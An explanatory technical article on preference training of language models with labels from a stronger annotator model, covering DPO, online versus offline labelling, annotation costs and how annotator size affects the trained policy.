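# Preference training that depends on a stronger annotator model: cost, access and self-labelling

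## How preference training works and who supplies the labels

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as better, and train the model to favour answers like the better ones. Paid annotators used to supply the labels. Today most labels come from another language model, usually stronger than the one being trained, so a team aligning its own model often depends on a model that someone else built and controls.

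A language model starts out as a predictor of text, and in that raw state it does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which a raw model may simply continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers, by making this loss as small as possible:

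$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the good answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The training data contains only answers to imitate, and somebody has to write each one. As Lambert says, it is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, and preference training uses that difference.

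A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The person or model that marks them is the annotator (many papers say "judge"), and the model in training is the policy. For example, the prompt might be "My bread came out dense. What went wrong?" One answer is "The dough probably did not rise long enough. Let it double in size before baking, and check that the yeast is still active." The other is "Bread is a staple food, and many factors affect its texture." The annotator marks the first as chosen and the second as rejected. These marks are relative, so the first answer is still the better of the two even if it is wrong because the yeast was fine and the oven was at fault.

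### What training does with a pair

The older use of preference pairs goes through a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number for the answer's quality. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices: the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers fit the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Then comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely, under the objective

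$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second term penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without this term, the policy could drift towards odd answers that the reward model has never seen and scores unreliably. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

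Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. For any reward $r$, mathematicians already knew the form of the policy that best satisfies the objective above:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling, so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Solving for the reward of an answer gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the reference, plus a term that comes from the rescaling. That term is the awkward part, because it involves a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it takes the same value for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model needs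 only the difference between their rewards. The term cancels. With the policy in training put in the place of the best policy, each answer gets the score

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(x,y), \qquad \rho(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model, the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

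- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, whose weights $\theta$ change during training.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, whose weights stay fixed.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how closely the policy must stay to the reference.
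- $\hat r$ is the score just defined, and $\rho$ is the probability ratio inside it.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

The score $\hat r$ measures how far the policy has raised or lowered the probability of an answer since training began. Rafailov and colleagues treat it as an implicit reward, meaning one that comes from the policy itself. The loss depends only on how far the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected one's, and it falls as that gap grows. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often drop, with the rejected answer's dropping further.

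The annotator affects this formula only by deciding which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. A wrong label swaps them, so the update pushes the worse answer up and the better one down. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each pair has a weight $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. This weight grows when the policy's own ordering disagrees with the label. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. Suppose that later on the policy scores the better bread answer 2 points above the worse one. The pair's weight is then about 0.12 if the label is correct and about 0.88 if it is wrong, so the wrong label produces a push about seven times as hard, in the wrong direction. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, removing the weighting could make the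 model degenerate, but the weighting assumes that the label is right.

That premise often fails, and much recent work modifies the loss function to compensate. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) cites earlier findings that results get worse as the share of wrong labels rises, and lists half a dozen remedies, including softening every label according to an estimated error rate. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and lets the training procedure override the annotator's labels. It uses the gap between policy and reference as evidence of whether a pair's label is correct, reversed or close to a tie, and adjusts the update to match. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won 60.5% of comparisons against plain DPO on average, while the next-best method won 55.5%. The danger is that the policy confirms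 its own mistakes. Cho and colleagues tested for this and found the sorting stable, but the quality of the original labels still matters with any correction of this kind.

### Where the answers come from

A preference pair consists of two answers and a label, and the source of the answers determines when the annotator must be available. In offline training, the annotator labels all the pairs before training starts. In online training, the policy generates new answers during training, and the annotator compares them as training proceeds. Mixed training uses both kinds of pair. Answers are on-policy if they come from the current policy or a recent copy of it, and off-policy if they come from any other model.

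Researchers use "online", "offline" and "on-policy" inconsistently. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that "online" and "offline" have no agreed definition, and classes a method as online if feedback arrives in real time. By that definition RLHF is online and ordinary DPO is offline, although some researchers call even RLHF offline when the reward model stays fixed. Many methods called online DPO collect their pairs in batches after each model update, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes as only partly online. According to Lambert, people who collect preference data call answers "on-policy" if they come from any model in the same family.

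DPO is a loss function and works with either kind of data. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the online form. At every iteration, the current policy generates two answers, a language model picks one, and a DPO update is applied to the policy. The annotator model must therefore be available throughout training.

Offline training is easier and cheaper because it avoids this repeated sampling and scoring. Its weakness, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), is that the policy can learn only from the comparisons already collected. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point mathematically: if an excellent answer never appears in any pair, the DPO loss contains no direct signal to make it more likely. Experiments in *Understanding the performance gap between online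 and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) had already suggested that on-policy sampling matters for results. How much it matters probably depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy answers helped most in mathematics and coding, where an answer is right or wrong, while off-policy answers did better in creative writing and personal recommendations, and a mixture beat either kind alone.

### From paid people to models

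In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used preference training to teach programs to play Atari games, asking people which of two stretches of play looked better. Five years later, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a landmark in applying the technique to language models and the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers to some 33,000 more. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a model over a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Similarly, when an annotator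 model supplies the labels, the model being trained learns the annotator's preferences.

AI feedback, meaning preference labels from a language model, dates from late 2022, when Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model compare answers against written principles. That work mixed human and machine labels and left open how the two compare. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), using a large version of PaLM 2 as the annotator and the smallest version as the policy, the model being trained. They gave the annotator a text with two candidate answers and measured the probability it assigned to "1" and "2" as the preferred answer. Because the order of the answers affected the choice, they repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the results. In summarization, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the model that had only been fine-tuned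 in 71% of comparisons, against 73% for the policy trained on human labels, a difference that was not significant. In harmless dialogue, 88% of the AI-labelled policy's answers were rated harmless, against 76% for the human-labelled policy. Lee and colleagues estimated that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The tasks were narrow (summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue), but on those tasks the results gave little reason to pay human annotators.

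Their set-up also illustrates two roles that are easy to confuse, the annotator and the evaluator. The large PaLM 2 model was a stronger annotator, meaning one more capable than the policy. The human raters were the evaluators, who score the finished policy and have no part in its training. When the policy, or a copy of it, annotates the policy's own answers, this is called self-labelling.

In 2023, preference labels became available to download. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rated the answers in UltraFeedback, the first widely used public dataset of this type. DPO let small teams train on such data without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The chat model Zephyr-β showed in October 2023 that the combination worked, and later work, including the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024, built on it.

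Machine labels are now the default, at least where practice is public. Lambert writes that most popular datasets for DPO consist of a frontier model's judgments of other models' answers. The annotator can also be an open-weight model: *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses Qwen 3 235B to label data for training models of 8 billion parameters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, uses no large annotator at this stage. Instead, a public reward model of 8 billion parameters scores the policy's fresh answers. The prompts come from an Anthropic collection of human comparisons, but the training does not use the human labels. Because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met complicated constraints, the developers had to leave instruction-following and agentic prompts out of the stage. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, many recipes now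 add a separate round of reinforcement learning in which a program verifies the result, and preference labels matter most for tasks where no such check exists.

People still supply some preference labels, and Lambert reports that companies regard human preference data as a major advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels have little noise but a strong bias. This difference is important for DPO because correct labels on similar pairs counteract a careless person's random mistakes, whereas an annotator that favours long answers pushes the policy in the same direction thousands of times, so the policy learns to be long-winded. Most teams still choose on price. By Lambert's figures for 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, and one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

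Anyone who needs labels today has to consider what they cost, who may obtain them, and whether a model can supply its own. The total cost depends on how many pairs a training run uses and how often it calls the annotator. Access can be a problem because the strongest annotators usually belong to another company. Interest in self-labelling grew partly out of this problem. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) attributes the interest in a model's feedback on its own answers to the fact that outside models are not always accessible.

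## Where the annotator is called in offline, online and mixed training, and what it costs

If the annotator finishes labelling before training starts, it can be slow, and its owner can later withdraw it without harming the run. In online training, every update waits for new labels, so a slow annotator delays training and losing access to it interrupts the run.

### Where the ranking happens

Offline training runs in four steps:

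1. Developers collect prompts.
2. One or more models write several answers to each prompt.
3. The annotator ranks the answers, and the developers store a better and a worse one as a preference pair.
4. The policy trains on the stored pairs.

All the ranking happens in step 3. The answers may come from any model, including the policy. In *OffSeeker* (2026), a recipe for agents that carry out long research tasks, the fine-tuned policy attempts each task several times and a strong language model scores the attempts. DPO then trains the policy on about 21,000 pairs in which the chosen attempt scored strictly higher than the rejected one. The developers chose this method to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning.

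Online training repeats steps 2 to 4 for every update, with the current policy writing the answers each time. A run of 10,000 updates needs the annotator 10,000 times, each time for a whole batch of pairs. Many teams use a method between offline and online training, called iterative or semi-online training, which works in rounds. In each round, a copy of the current policy answers a large set of prompts, the annotator ranks the answers, and the policy trains on them for a while. A fresh copy of the policy then starts the next round. The annotator is needed only while it ranks each round's answers.

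In mixed training the stored pairs already have labels, so the annotator only needs to rank the policy's own answers, and developers can choose when it does this. Pan and colleagues, who list frequent annotator calls as a drawback of online methods, generate one batch of on-policy answers before training, so the annotator finishes ranking before the first update, as in offline training. Developers who keep sampling during training need the annotator to be available then to rank the new answers.

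### Why old labels cannot rank new answers

A label records which of two particular texts the annotator preferred. In the earlier bread example, the annotator preferred the advice about rising time to the remark about staple foods. Later in training, the policy no longer writes remarks about staple foods. It writes two sensible answers, one blaming the rising time and the other blaming too much flour, and the stored label doesn't show which of these is better. The annotator has to compare the new answers before the DPO loss can be computed on them.

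*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates two causes of the mismatch between the stored answers and the policy's own. First, the stored answers usually came from other models, so they differ from the policy's answers from the start. Fine-tuning the policy on them before preference training can narrow that gap. Second, training steadily moves the policy away from its starting point, and no preparation can prevent that.

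A reward model can score any text, but its scores may become unreliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. Guo and colleagues tested this by using a reward model to rank answers in online DPO. With Gemini Pro as the evaluator, the resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons against one trained with a large language model ranking the answers directly. Retraining the reward model alongside the policy is possible in theory, but it would make training more complicated and expensive.

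Developers usually choose an annotator larger than the policy, partly because the comparisons are hard. Two answers from the same policy tend to be more alike than answers from a strong and a weak model, and good answers are harder to tell apart than bad ones, so the comparisons get harder as the policy improves. An annotator with the same blind spots as the policy would probably miss the errors that most need correcting, and in online training nobody reviews the labels before the policy learns from them. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, online training lost its advantage over offline training when the annotator was small.

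### Two offline pipelines

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of GPT-4 ratings using 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 down to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. They deliberately included models of different sizes from the same family. Otherwise one family's style might always have gone with good answers, and a model trained on the data could have learned the style instead of the quality.

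GPT-4 then scored the resulting 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received written criteria for each score, had to give a reason, and saw all four answers to a prompt at once, which kept its scoring consistent. Scoring the answers together also took only four calls per prompt, one for each aspect, whereas comparing all six possible pairs in both orders would have taken twelve. The whole dataset therefore needed about 256,000 scoring calls. GPT-4 also wrote a separate critique of every answer, which at least doubled the number of calls. DPO doesn't use the critiques, so a team that only wants preference pairs can leave them out.

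*Tulu 3* (2024) updated this pipeline for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, replacing the older models in the pool and adding some answers from the policy itself. GPT-4o rated four answers per prompt on the same four aspects. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random answer with a lower average became the rejected one. The final mix held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion one. A minority of pairs needed no ranking, because the rejected answer responded to a deliberately altered prompt.

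The developers chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast through OpenAI's batch service. Several other annotators gave similar results. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of annotating the smaller mix at about $10,000, or just under 4 cents a prompt. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Even at a generous $10 per GPU-hour, that is $800, less than a tenth of the annotation cost. The paper's own recipe matches the result without GPT-4o.

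Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained the same models on several public datasets with identical settings, and the larger, newer Tülu 3 dataset gave better results than UltraFeedback. A Llama model averaged 50.1 across 14 benchmarks before preference training, 51.4 after training on UltraFeedback and 54.0 after training on the Tülu 3 data. The gap was smaller for a Qwen model, which averaged 58.4 with UltraFeedback and 59.6 with Tülu 3. Size explains part of the difference. In *Tulu 3*, adding more distinct prompts kept improving the policy, while expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by reusing the same prompts brought no gain on average. Money for labels is therefore better spent on new prompts than on extra comparisons for old ones. Newer answers and labels probably explain some of the rest, since those regenerated by the newer pipeline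 beat the originals on the same prompts.

### Online AI feedback

The early online method is Guo and colleagues' online AI feedback. It used the models and labelling method of Lee and colleagues. A large PaLM 2 model labelled pairs of answers from the smallest PaLM 2 model, judging each pair in both orders. At each training step, the policy wrote two answers to each of 128 prompts, the annotator labelled the pairs, and DPO updated the policy.

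Human raters compared the online policy with one that DPO had trained offline. On summaries of Reddit posts, the online policy won 64% of comparisons and lost 8%, with the rest tied. It won 59% and lost 20% on helpful dialogue, and won 60% and lost 4% on harmless dialogue. The online policy wrote longer answers, which raters often favour, but on the summaries it also scored higher among answers of similar length.

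Offline DPO's win rate against the fine-tuned starting model dropped sharply at around step 3,500, a sign of overfitting to the stored pairs. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after step 4,000. By then the annotator had ranked 512,000 fresh pairs, which took more than a million judgements because it judged each pair in both orders.

The comparison also changed both the annotator and the timing of the labels. The offline policy learned from human labels on stored answers, while the online policy learned from PaLM 2's labels on its own answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the change of annotator rather than the timing.

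### What fresh answers add

Later experiments hold the annotator fixed. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B at Meta and varied only how often the model that writes the answers received the policy's latest weights. In their offline runs, the policy wrote all the answers before training, so even these were on-policy at the start. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a public 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked the answers to general requests. In the table below, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are benchmarks on which a GPT-4 model compares the policy's answers with a reference model's.

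| Training | Answer-writing model updated | Math500 (% correct) | AlpacaEval (% won) | Arena-Hard (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | before training only | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

Training in rounds gave most of the benefit in two of the three columns. In mathematics, even an interval of 100 steps did as well as fully online training, but training at that interval was unstable for general requests.

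Online training did much better than offline training, but it also used many more labels. For general requests, the runs lasted up to 1,500 steps on only 1,000 prompts, or nearly fifty passes over the data. An offline run reuses the same stored answers on every pass, while an online run gets new answers and new labels each time. Part of online training's gain may come from seeing many more distinct pairs. The experiment does not test how offline training would do with fifty times as many prompts, a comparison that someone with a fixed labelling budget would need.

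The source of the answers makes less difference when the number of pairs is equal. *SIMPLEMIX* compared stored answers from other models with answers sampled once from the policy, and had a 27-billion-parameter reward model rank both kinds. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B won 27.9% of comparisons after training on UltraFeedback's answers and 27.3% after training on its own. An even mixture reached 29.4%. Across two models and two datasets, the mixture beat the better single source by 1.5 to 5.9 points. These averages don't show the split by task noted earlier, in which on-policy answers added 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding but lowered scores by about 3 points in each of the open-ended tasks.

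*AIR* (2025) mixed the two sources within each pair, pairing one answer from the policy with each of four from other models. This beat pairs from other models alone by 1.38 points on average and pairs from the policy alone by 2.56. Neither this mixture nor the one in *SIMPLEMIX* needs an annotator during training, so mixing is the cheapest improvement available to a team with limited access to one.

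How much a policy gains from training on its own answers also depends on the quality of those answers. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for one or two rounds and used the same small ranking model for all the labelling. The figures are AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

| Policy | Before training | One round, stored answers | One round, own answers | Stored answers, then own |
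|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Llama, which Meta had already trained extensively to follow instructions, did best with its own answers from the start, and two rounds of training on them brought it to 44.5%. Zephyr needed stored answers first. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got worse when its first round used its own answers. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a policy first needs varied answers to learn what the annotator prefers, and later needs high-quality answers to refine its behaviour. *Large Language Model Post-Training* makes a simpler point that also fits the Phi-2 result. Online preference training can only work with the answers the policy produces, so ranking two poor answers cannot supply a good one.

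This suggests training a weak policy first on stored pairs, which are free to download, and paying for labels on its own answers once those answers are reasonably good.

### Working out the bill

The number of annotator calls is a product of four quantities:

$$N = P \times C \times O \times R$$

The cost follows from the tokens in each call (a token is a word or a piece of one):

$$\text{cost} = N \times (t_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}})$$

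- $P$ is the number of prompts.
- $C$ is the number of comparisons per prompt.
- $O$ is the number of answer orders, which is 2 if the annotator sees each pair both ways round to cancel its preference for a position.
- $R$ is the number of rounds in which the policy writes new answers.
- $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens the annotator reads and writes in one call.
- $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of one input token and one output token.

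Labelling one pair of answers for each of 60,000 prompts in a single offline round takes 120,000 calls if the annotator judges each pair in both orders. An input of 1,500 tokens per call is realistic, since prompts in UltraFeedback average 185 tokens and answers 305, so a prompt with two answers comes to about 800, leaving 700 for instructions and criteria. An output of 300 tokens allows for a short explanation. At these lengths, the round uses 180 million input tokens and 36 million output tokens. If $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices in dollars per million tokens, it costs $180\,p_{\text{in}} + 36\,p_{\text{out}}$ dollars.

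Prices differ between providers and change often, so the next table uses round, assumed rates. The frontier model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The open-weight model, rented from a hosting company, costs $0.50 and $2. The last two rows use the batch size of Guo and colleagues. They saw the policy's behaviour change after about 2,000 steps and ran their longest comparison to about 12,000.

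| Training run | Pairs | Calls | Frontier model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, one round | 60,000 | 120,000 | $1,800 | $162 |
| Three rounds | 180,000 | 360,000 | $5,400 | $486 |
| Online, 2,000 steps | 256,000 | 512,000 | $7,680 | $691 |
| Online, 12,000 steps | 1,536,000 | 3,072,000 | $46,080 | $4,147 |

In the first row, the frontier model works out at 3 cents a pair, close to the cost per prompt of the Tülu 3 labels. At the Tülu 3 rate, labelling 60,000 prompts would cost about $2,200.

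Human labels cost far more. At Lambert's figure of a dollar or more per label, the same 60,000 pairs would cost at least $60,000, and at ten dollars a prompt they would cost $600,000. The longest online run in the table would need more than $1.5 million of human labels, and the raters would have to keep pace with the training loop. Online preference training at this scale is therefore hardly possible without a machine annotator.

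Output tokens deserve the most attention because their number depends heavily on the annotator's settings. In this example they make up half of the frontier bill, and an annotator that returns only its choice nearly eliminates that half. Reasoning models can instead produce many more output tokens. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to assess research plans written by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and allowed it up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning for each judgement. If all 120,000 calls in the offline example used the full allowance, the reasoning alone would cost $96,000 at the assumed frontier rate, more than the cheapest human labels. The paper treats training directly on the large model's scores as an upper limit on performance and calls it "not practically tractable". Its own methods use the expensive model sparingly,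 to guide a cheaper one that does the routine scoring.

### Costs outside the price list

In a fully online run, the training hardware may stand idle while the annotator works. If each batch of labels takes ten seconds to come back, 12,000 steps add 33 hours of waiting. With the 32 training GPUs that Lanchantin and colleagues used, that would waste more than 1,000 GPU-hours. Semi-online training removes much of this waiting, because the answers for a whole interval can go to the annotator in parallel, but it does not reduce the number of calls as long as every step uses new pairs. Offline labelling can also use the bulk services that providers usually sell at a discount, which are too slow for an online run.

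Running an open-weight annotator locally avoids the provider's queue and fees, but it requires hardware. Qwen 3 235B, the annotator in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, has 235 billion parameters, which take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the weights alone need six GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed weights need fewer GPUs but may reduce quality. For an offline job, a team can rent the GPUs for a few days. An online run needs them from the first step to the last, and they cost the same whether they are busy or idle.

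A smaller annotator needs much less hardware. Lanchantin and colleagues added only 8 GPUs to their 32 for generating answers during training. Online methods that also need a reward model and reinforcement learning use more compute. In *Tulu 3*, one such run took about 28 hours on two machines, while an offline DPO run took about 4 hours on one. The online run used about fourteen times as much machine time, and the scores were similar.

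A final, less obvious problem arises when a team changes annotators, because two annotators will disagree on many pairs. Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers in public datasets with an independent reward model. It agreed with the recorded order in only 70–80% of pairs in both the Tülu 3 data and UltraFeedback. The reward model may well be wrong in many of the cases where they disagree, but a team that labels half its data with one annotator and half with another risks training the policy on two conflicting standards.

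Relabelling everything with a new annotator costs as much as labelling it the first time, $1,800 in the offline example, although the stored answers remain usable. A trial in which the new annotator relabels 1,000 pairs in both orders takes 2,000 calls and costs $30 at the same rate. This gives a fair estimate of how many labels would flip.

In online training there is no stored dataset to relabel, and changing the standard can be as simple as giving the annotator a new instruction. Guo and colleagues told the annotator to prefer answers that were "helpful and very short", and the policy's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human quality ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, still slightly above the fine-tuned starting model's 3.19. The new policy still needed another full training run, with new annotator calls.

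## How strong the annotator has to be

In the worked example above, a frontier annotator cost about eleven times as much as an open-weight one. A stronger annotator usually labels pairs more accurately, but it is much less certain that better labels produce a better policy. In several experiments, policies trained on a small annotator's labels were about as good as those trained on a large one's.

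### Measuring an annotator

Researchers usually measure an annotator's strength by giving it pairs of answers that people have already judged and counting how often it prefers the same answer they did.

General capability can matter less than training on human comparisons when people's preferences are specific to the task. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests how well models predict people's verdicts on chatbot answers that contain advertising. Eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4, were given the same prompt and no training for the task. The best scored 48.1% in one test condition and 50.3% in the other. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, started below all eight but scored 50.5% and 55.8% after training on human comparisons.

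Larger annotators do better on general chat. *The Fellowship of the LLMs* (2024) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On PandaLM, a set of pairs with human verdicts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.52, the 70B version 0.60 and GPT-4o 0.69. The gaps were much smaller on another set, MT-Bench, where the same models scored 0.34, 0.39 and 0.41.

A good annotator should also prefer the same answer regardless of the order in which the two appear. Lee and colleagues measured both properties in three sizes of PaLM 2, using summaries of Reddit posts.

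| PaLM 2 annotator | Agreement with people | Chose the same position after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| Extra small | 62.7% | 56% |

The extra-small model chose by position more often than by content. When it picked the same position after the answers were swapped, it picked the second 99% of the time, while the large model favoured the first just as strongly. Averaging the results from both orders removes this bias, but it doesn't show which answer is better when the model chose by position alone. These models date from 2023, and current annotators may do much better. The 1,000-pair relabelling trial described earlier also measures how often swapping the answers changes a new annotator's preference.

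Human annotators of the same dataset agree with each other 73–77% of the time. The large model reached 78%, but Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where people had been confident, which are presumably easier. Agreement also depends on the prompt. Detailed criteria and a request to reason first raised it from 76.1% to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed criteria lowered it to 69.8%, so a bad prompt can reduce agreement more than using a smaller model does.

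Annotators that don't favour longer answers are harder to find. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that in a fifth of the pairs labelled by a GPT annotator, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Part of this gap comes from the answers themselves, because better models tend to write more. Geng and colleagues came closer to isolating the annotator's effect by having GPT-4o relabel pairs whose original labels simply favoured the larger model's answer. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, which they attribute to the annotator's preference for length.

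The Olmo developers dealt with this by dropping chat pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. The resulting policy scored lower on some benchmarks, particularly in mathematics, but the developers preferred its answers. It was also the stronger model after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

People also favour longer answers. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on AI labels, and its summaries averaged 164 characters, against 132 for the fine-tuned model it started from. They estimated that at equal length its win rate would fall from 71% to 59%. High agreement with people may therefore mean that an annotator shares their bias towards long answers, so agreement and length bias need separate tests.

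GPT labels did better than the simple size rule on one aspect of style other than length. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), an Olmo 3 policy trained on GPT-labelled pairs flattered users by agreeing with them less often than one trained on pairs ordered by model size.

### Changing the annotator and measuring the policy

Lee and colleagues repeated their summarization experiment with the extra-small PaLM 2 as the annotator, the same size as the policy. Its agreement with people was 15 points lower than the large model's, but the resulting policy performed about as well. Raters preferred it to the fine-tuned starting model in 68% of comparisons, against 71% for the policy trained on the large model's labels. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and after correction for length both policies were preferred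 in 59% of comparisons.

How the annotator's verdicts were used mattered more than the annotator's size. In both of these runs, the labels first trained a reward model, which then scored the policy's answers. In a third run, the extra-small annotator scored each answer directly on a scale from 1 to 10. That policy won 74% of comparisons with the starting model, or 65% after the length correction. A small annotator used directly therefore did at least as well as a large one used through a reward model, but direct scoring requires running the annotator throughout training.

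Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, went down to an annotator of 125 million parameters. They used about 100,000 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Half of the pairs trained the annotator. It then labelled the other half without seeing the human labels, and the policy trained on the result with DPO. A second policy trained on the same pairs with the original human labels. The evaluator was a large reward model. These are its average scores for a 1.3-billion-parameter policy:

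| Source of the labels | Preparation | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | trained on human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | trained on human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | trained on human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | prompt only | 4.52 |

Among the trained annotators, a 64-fold increase in size added 0.07. GPT-4 came last, but it was the only model that had not trained on the dataset's human labels, so its result reflects that lack of training more than its strength. Larger policies also scored higher with the small annotator's labels than with human ones, for example 6.91 against 6.69 at 13 billion parameters. However, the two kinds of policy were about even when GPT-4 evaluated them on a sample of 100 prompts, so it is safer to conclude that the small annotator's labels matched human ones.

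Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, repeated the method with more models. They measured how often a reward model scored the policy's answer above the answer from the fine-tuned model it started from, so 50% means no improvement. On dialogue, weak labels did slightly better than human ones, averaging 61.2% against 59.9% for OPT policies and 68.1% against 67.3% for Qwen policies. On summaries, the result depended on the annotator. Labels from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters again matched human labels, but labels from OPT-125M averaged 50.0%, which is no improvement, against 55.2% for human labels. Tao and Li had found that OPT-125M's labels did better than human ones on the same summarization dataset. Both groups report single runs, so differences of a few points between runs are probably not reliable.

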